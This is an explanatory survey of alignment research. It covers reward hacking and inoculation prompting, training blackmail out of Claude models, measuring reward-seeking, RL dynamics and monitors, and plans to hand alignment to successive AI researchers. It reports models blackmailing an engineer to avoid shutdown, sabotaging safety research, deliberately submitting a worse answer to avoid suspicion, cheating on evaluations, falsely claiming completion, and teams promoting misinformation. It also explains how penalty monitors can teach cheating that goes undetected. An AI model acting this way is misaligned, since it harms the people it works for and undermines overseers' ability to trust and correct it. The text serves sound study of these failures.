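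Developers are unlikely to train a model on insecure code by accident, but they do accidentally reward cheating. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers studied its effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

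One remedy, inoculation prompting, changes only the training prompt, which now tells the model that cheating is acceptable on this task. The model still cheats because cheating earns the reward, but it shows much less misalignment elsewhere.

A prompt can change what a model learns from the same response. Each rewarded response can be treated as evidence about what kind of assistant the model should be, although training doesn't literally calculate this. Suppose that, given an ordinary prompt, an obliging assistant would cheat 1% of the time and a deceitful one 50% of the time. If the deceitful character starts with a weight of 1%, one rewarded cheat raises it to about 34%. If the prompt permits cheating, the obliging assistant might cheat 45% of the time while the deceitful one still cheats 50% of the time. The same cheat then raises the deceitful character's weight only to about 1.1%. Similarly,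 a guesthouse manager whose owner asks them to game the review system as an exercise can learn how to game it without concluding that the owner wants a dishonest manager.

Inoculation prompting is evidence against the claim that reward hacking implies broad misalignment, since the hacking continued while most of the misalignment went away. But it is only a partial remedy, because the model still learns how to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also cites later work in which models trained this way generalized in undesirable ways.

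Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* goes further, tentatively proposing that developers design a set of relatively harmless reward-seeking traits and make them the most likely result of any reward hacking that training fails to prevent. Developers could then influence which bad motivation a model learns if flawed rewards are going to produce one.

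### Improvement that spreads

Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later compared ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged how often it misbehaved over three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

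| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with responses that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

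Every example in the 30-million-token set showed an assistant turning down a temptation very similar to those in the tests, but training on it only brought the rate down to 15%. Responses that explained why the bad action was wrong helped much more. The advice data was a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set and worked as well, even though in its examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

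The last step in making this dataset mattered more than the subject of the advice. In that step, Claude rewrote each response while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

A separate automated audit covered a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern. Its training included dilemmas like the tests and brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. A model can therefore pass a test without improving in the way the test was meant to measure,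 which is why Aligned-PAC keeps some requirements out of training. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such dilemmas risky because it removes a warning sign and may leave the underlying problem in place.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour more when the responses came after an instruction to stop at nothing. A merely obedient assistant would often give in to such an instruction, so a refusal is stronger evidence of good principles. This fits the explanation of inoculation prompting, in which permission to cheat makes a bad response less informative about character.

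Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training. Claude 4 had learned to behave well in chats, but its safety training included almost no examples of tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, it may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

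They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none of which were aimed at the test scenarios. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to harmlessness training also sped up improvement on the tests, even though the tools were useless in the training tasks.

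This is good evidence of transfer, with two reservations. The researchers kept the test scenarios out of the advice data, but they used the tests to compare many versions of their datasets. Selecting the best-scoring version makes its score higher than it would be on a fresh test, so the audit is more convincing than the 1% figure. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that rewards it, so less blackmail does not imply less cheating.

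In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice result, which shows that broad transfer is possible, but not that it is common. Most of the datasets in that comparison transferred badly or needed far more text, and the successful one came after a lot of trial and error.

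### Whether the improvement carries over to other models

OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could train traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, and that this improved results on several other alignment benchmarks. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with new data because OpenAI's was not available. Its main model was GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with public weights. Over 100 training steps, the model improved in areas the training hadn't covered and on general alignment benchmarks. It also became harder to steer into misbehaviour with prompts that assigned it a harmful persona.

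The same recipe gave much weaker results on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that newer models have less room to improve and would need better data than theirs. If that is right, the size of the transfer depends on the model's starting point as well as the traits.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether fixes transfer between measures of the same failure. They had AI agents search for ways to train small models with public weights to reduce one of ten failures at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or reward hacking. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero.

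For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize, which supports using several measures of each failure. These findings don't show that reducing deception also reduces reward hacking, because each search targeted one failure.

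### Reward-seeking as a common cause

Many kinds of behaviour could change together if they all depend on a model's beliefs about what will earn reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour is guided by its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

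To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing what the grader wants and what another authority wants. The two always want opposite things.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

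In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, and it adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must support the law. The researchers solved this problem with documents that explicitly say two authorities disagree, so the model can't please both. They then tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and it identified the right authority each time on short coding tasks.

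They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise to its supervisor in order to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by

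$$\frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91} \approx 68$$

in the late version, but only by about 2 in the early one. The documents may have had other effects too. In the early version, both sets made broken promises much rarer than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

The result was similar for harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, although the strength of the trend varied. When other authorities conflicted, such as users and EU law, the model's choices changed comparatively little. This is a useful control, because a model that was simply becoming more responsive to the documents should have changed there too.

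Training a model to reward hack by cheating on tests seems to make it more sensitive in general to its beliefs about the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger model with public weights, these beliefs shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to reward hack, they shifted it by 86 points.

The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers always makes a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently.

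### Why some traits spread during training

Several researchers have borrowed ideas from evolution to explain these differences. In the simplest version, training makes a behaviour more common if it earns more than the alternatives. If a fraction π of the model's attempts show the behaviour, g is its advantage in reward and c is a constant that depends on the training method, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = c\,g.$$

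If cg is 0.01 per round of training, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts reaches 50% after about 460 rounds, while one that starts in 0.01% of attempts takes about 920.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this type to predict the results of reinforcement learning before it begins. The developers fitted the constant to one run and compared the predictions with 318 others. They predicted changes in behaviour more accurately by combining how common each behaviour was at the start with its advantage in reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's existing traits influence what reinforcement learning amplifies. This would help explain why the documents about Claude's constitution had a lasting effect.

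The equation also suggests why reward-seeking is hard to remove. If a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one earn the same reward, g is zero and training doesn't tend to replace one with the other. More varied training tasks don't help if the reward-seeking model can work out what each grader rewards.

More variety in the training tasks might even make the problem worse. Suppose a model can earn reward either with a trick that works in one kind of task or by working out what the grader will reward (reward-seeking), which works in all of them. The trick starts with odds of 1 to 10, and reward-seeking with odds of 1 to 1,000. Over the whole of training, the odds of a behaviour that always earns reward are multiplied by 10,000. If all the tasks are of one kind, this happens to both behaviours, and the odds of the trick stay 100 times as high. If the same amount of training covers 100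 kinds of task, each with its own trick, only a hundredth of the training reinforces each trick, and its odds rise by about 10%. All of the training still reinforces reward-seeking, so its odds reach 10 to 1.

This example does not account for how a behaviour's advantage shrinks as the behaviour becomes common, but *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a more careful toy model. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate after training even if it was very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and researchers could use such measurements to compare and test them.

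Kutasov and colleagues recommend varied training because it helps good behaviour generalize. This is consistent with the toy model, in which varied training favours any general strategy that earns reward, whether that is acting on good principles or pleasing the grader. The outcome depends on which strategy is more common at the start and whether the two ever earn different rewards.

By the same reasoning, harm could spread to behaviour that training never rewards. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions and gain or lose influence during training. If one such computation produces both successful cheating and sabotage, rewarding the cheating also strengthens the sabotage. Zhang and colleagues found similar internal shifts on training and test prompts, which is consistent with this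 explanation but doesn't identify the computation.

### Improvements that make something else worse

Developers can use an automated monitor to detect and penalize reward hacking during training. This reduces the hacking that the monitor detects, but Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that it can also teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Undetected cheating still earns the full reward, and the penalty discourages the detectable cheating that would otherwise be the main alternative.

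Instead of penalising the cheating that a monitor detects, researchers can let the model learn from it, but only in a designated set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, deleting these parameters could also prevent cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, so the two kinds of cheating seem to share some mechanisms there. Whether fixing one also fixes the other depends on the method, because deletion can remove both, but a penalty can reduce detected cheating without reducing the undetected kind.

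Training a reward-seeking model against one kind of misbehaviour may only teach it what graders want in that situation. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They also describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Judged only by its score, this model would look more honest than one that submitted the perfect solution.

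### Dependence or a shared cause

Suppose a guesthouse manager starts keeping honest accounts, and the kitchen becomes cleaner too. The accounts may have revealed how much food was going bad, so the first improvement led to the second. Alternatively, the manager may have become more conscientious, which improved both, or may have heard that one of the guests is an inspector. The owner could test this by giving the accounts to an honest bookkeeper and changing nothing else. The kitchen should then become cleaner only if the first explanation is right.

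Researchers can rarely run such a clean test on a neural network, because fine-tuning that changes one behaviour also changes weights that affect other behaviours. If blackmail, sabotage and framing others all become rarer after training on advice, that doesn't show that any of them depends on another, because a change in how the model represents its own character could explain all three.

Intervening on a suspected cause gives better evidence than correlating benchmark scores, which can't show what influences a model's behaviour, however many models are compared. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that represented its grader. Suppressing this activity changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the activity was influencing what the model did.

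It is harder to rule out that the trained model behaves well because it suspects a test. The blackmail scenario couldn't have been in Claude Sonnet 4's pretraining data, because Anthropic published it later. But the advice data might have taught the model that an easy opportunity to do wrong is probably a test. In the example Kutasov and colleagues print, the trained model gives ethical reasons for refusing, such as the engineer's privacy, but the reasons a model gives don't always determine its behaviour.

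Asking directly about graders has the same weakness. When Højmark and colleagues used a prompt to describe a conflict between a grader and users, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the users. This is one reason they instil beliefs through fine-tuning. They suggest that the method could also measure other tendencies that awareness of testing distorts. Researchers could teach one copy of the advice-trained model that blackmail dilemmas are usually tests, and another copy that they usually aren't. If the second copy blackmailed people more often, the low rate in the original experiment would partly reflect the model's belief that it was being tested.

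## Handing the problem to an aligned AI researcher

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the AI agents that searched for training fixes were doing a simple kind of alignment research. A much more ambitious plan is to have AI do most alignment research, including the parts that people find hardest. People would then have to align only one system, which would help them align more capable ones. This would reduce the problem of aligning a superintelligence to that of building a trustworthy AI researcher.

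Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI that is aligned enough to help solve the alignment problem in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike argued that people may be unable to find a full solution unaided, but can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. The AI wouldn't need to be perfectly aligned or have access to the open internet, as long as it helped with the research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to solve alignment this way within four years, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

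### Which way the reduction runs

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith defines the goal as AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence could do all of this, so such an AI researcher is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also do it by building the researcher first.

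This argument reduces building the researcher to building the superintelligence. The plan needs the opposite reduction, which Carlsmith doesn't claim to have. Research at the level of top human experts might never be enough, or people might run out of time to do enough of it. Carlsmith argues that the researcher looks much easier to build and would speed up everything that follows. Carlsmith also expects any AI capable of taking over to be capable of top-level alignment research. Developers will therefore probably have a skilled enough system before they lose control, but getting the research out of it safely will be difficult.

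Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. It works like a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for the first case and then shows that each case implies the next:

- **Base case:** Agent 0 is trustworthy.
- **Step:** If Agent N is trustworthy, then Agent N and its human colleagues can produce a trustworthy Agent N+1, along with a reliable estimate of the risk that it is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

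Humans would align the first agent with great care, and each agent would then train a more capable successor and vouch for its alignment. The hope is that each successor is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so the predecessor can always do the research needed to align it.

Agent N+1 must behave well for the sequence to continue, but if it will help align Agent N+2, people must also be able to judge its research well enough to rely on it. Similarly, an honest manager who is a poor judge of character would end a line of good managers by choosing a bad successor.

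### The first researcher

Debate or Bengio's Scientist AI might produce an honest first agent. UK AISI hopes an honest system could work on other parts of alignment without any risk that it would sabotage the research. But UK AISI acknowledges that honesty isn't enough, because the agent could sincerely report that its successor was safe and be wrong.

The risk of honest mistakes depends on the type of research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work with a numerical measure of success, such as lowering a model's rate of reward hacking, and fairly optimistic about ordinary experimental science. In both, researchers have ways to discover their mistakes. Conceptual questions are harder because people have to settle them mainly by thinking, and philosophy and futurism have a weak record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first and using it to develop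 better ways of checking the rest.

The division is less clear in practice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine test for misbehaviour involves deciding which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. Someone must then decide what tests on today's models imply about more capable ones.

A scheming first agent would be worse than a mistaken one, since it could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Developers have some advantage at this stage because current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, though many models can also recognise tests, which limits this advantage.

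### Recognising good research

Handing alignment to an AI researcher requires people to tell good alignment research from bad. If experts make systematic mistakes in judging research, an AI trained to produce research they approve of also learns to make the errors they miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this makes errors in AI research harder to find than errors in human research. AI can also make mistakes that no human would think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

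Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People can catch many such errors today because they can check the code.

In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. A failed training run in capabilities research wastes time and money, but the developers can try again. A mistaken safety assessment, however, could lead them to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that developers can eventually tell from revenue whether AI has become more capable, but have only fallible human judgement to tell them whether it is aligned.

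Even if every paper is sound, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the new agent isn't scheming as if it is, and the researchers initially thought there was a 50% chance of scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, over fifty times as high as if the results were independent.

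The plan therefore still needs scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can handle this kind of correlated evidence. Prover-estimator debate, for example, works well only for stable arguments, and an argument that rests on one shared assumption isn't stable. One proposed remedy is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. The agent would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from these studies.

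The alternative is to train agents on research tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill generalizing to tasks they can't. For example, people might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it can then design a better one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, success at predicting their results doesn't either. And without a way to judge the new test, people can't check whether the skill has generalized.

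Carlsmith replies that the first researcher only has to match top human experts, and overseeing that is much easier than overseeing a superintelligence. People can also judge research partly by its source. A detective might believe a detailed alibi partly because an ordinary suspect couldn't invent one so consistent, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, good evidence that an AI is trying to do honest work would make its research easier to trust, even when people can't check every step.

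### Ten handovers

Small risks add up over a long sequence. If each of ten handovers has a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

Each handover would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time for a 95% chance of overall success. If the failures aren't independent, the overall chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

One reply is that people can catch errors between steps. Suppose a check catches 80% of failed handovers before anyone relies on the new agent, never rejects a successful one, and lets the developers retry that handover. The chance that all ten succeed then rises to about 90%. Another reply is that later agents may be better at checking, so the failure rate could fall as the sequence continues. But it could also rise, because more capable agents produce research that is harder to judge and can misbehave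 in more ways.

| Failure rate at each handover | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% |
| 5% every time, with a check that catches 80% of failures | 90% |
| 5% at first, then half the previous rate each time | 90% |
| 1% at first, then one and a half times the previous rate each time | 27% |

In the third case, the chance stays at about 90% no matter how many handovers follow. In the fourth, a much safer start leads to a worse result, so the trend matters more than the starting figure. Nobody has measured the trend for real handovers.

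The check in the second row also has to stay reliable after something has gone wrong. If Agent 4 is misaligned and nobody notices, it will help assess Agent 5. The developers would then need evidence that doesn't depend on Agent 4, such as checks by people or by earlier agents.

### The ignorant client

Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that the main bottleneck is the people who commission the research. Wentworth begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Such a client is also likely to hire the wrong expert and accept work that only looks right.

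Suppose someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Researchers look inside the model and find that it is only predicting what text would usually follow the question. Its answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good, but their boss concludes that the answer must be trustworthy because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Trying again wouldn't help, because nobody has noticed the mistake.

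A reviewer of the post replies that people can often check an idea they couldn't have invented. Otherwise, even a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is a strong reply to the claim that outsourcing can't work at all, but a weaker defence of trusting AI research as much as human research, because, as Carlsmith notes, people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. The reviewer also thinks outsourcing could work only if developers moved one step at a time, and worries that a reckless company would accept reckless advice from its own AI.

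Wentworth expects partial knowledge to help and advises people who want to outsource alignment to study its hardest problems themselves. A commenter on Leike's proposal gives a different reason to work on alignment now, which is that doing so may be a good way to learn how to automate it.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Automated research has done well on alignment problems where a score shows whether a method works. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles the induction step, which was to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's judgements. They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

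$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained model's score} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{score after training on true answers} - \text{weak model's score}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on the true answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

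The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they worked out some of the true answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

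The agents could see their PGR after every attempt, but calculating it requires the true answers, which people overseeing a superintelligence wouldn't have. The experiment therefore automates the search for a method but not the judgement of whether the method worked. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

Chen and colleagues tested something closer to a real handover. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

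This is good evidence that a model can help align a slightly stronger one when people have already defined what counts as success. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered ten known kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

In the main experiments, the agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures they had addressed. The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the researchers could not. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent had repeated the same training in the hope of a lucky score.

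### Whether aligned agents make an aligned team

Both experiments used several agents working together, and a full research programme might use thousands. In November 2026, Großmann argued that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that individually aligned agents can form a group that behaves badly.

Großmann's evidence includes an experiment by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same tasks to single copies of a model and to teams of copies. One task was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. Single copies of Claude Opus 4.1 usually added safeguards, such as filters for unreliable sources. The teams almost never did, and their recommenders promoted more misinformation.

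Dividing the work seems to have caused part of the problem. Agents with narrow tasks lost sight of ethical concerns that a single agent kept in mind. Reviewers didn't make up for this. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent did so without objecting, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. In a simulated consultancy, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. A team that divided up a safety assessment in the same way could miss a danger that nobody had been assigned to look for.

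The best answer to Großmann is that aligning individual agents better may remove much of the problem. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' disadvantage relative to single agents on a 0-to-1 ethics scale fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital task. In the news task, both improved, but the gap stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly even on its own. Großmann concedes that none of the studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

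Developers have to test the team as well as its individual agents. A perfectly aligned agent might notice that its team was about to cause harm and try to stop it, but tests of single agents can't establish that it would. In the induction, the claim that Agent N is trustworthy would have to cover all its copies working together. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can magnify, create or reverse biases, and that these effects don't grow in simple proportion to the number of agents. Tests on a team of nine may therefore be a poor guide to how a team of thousands would behave.
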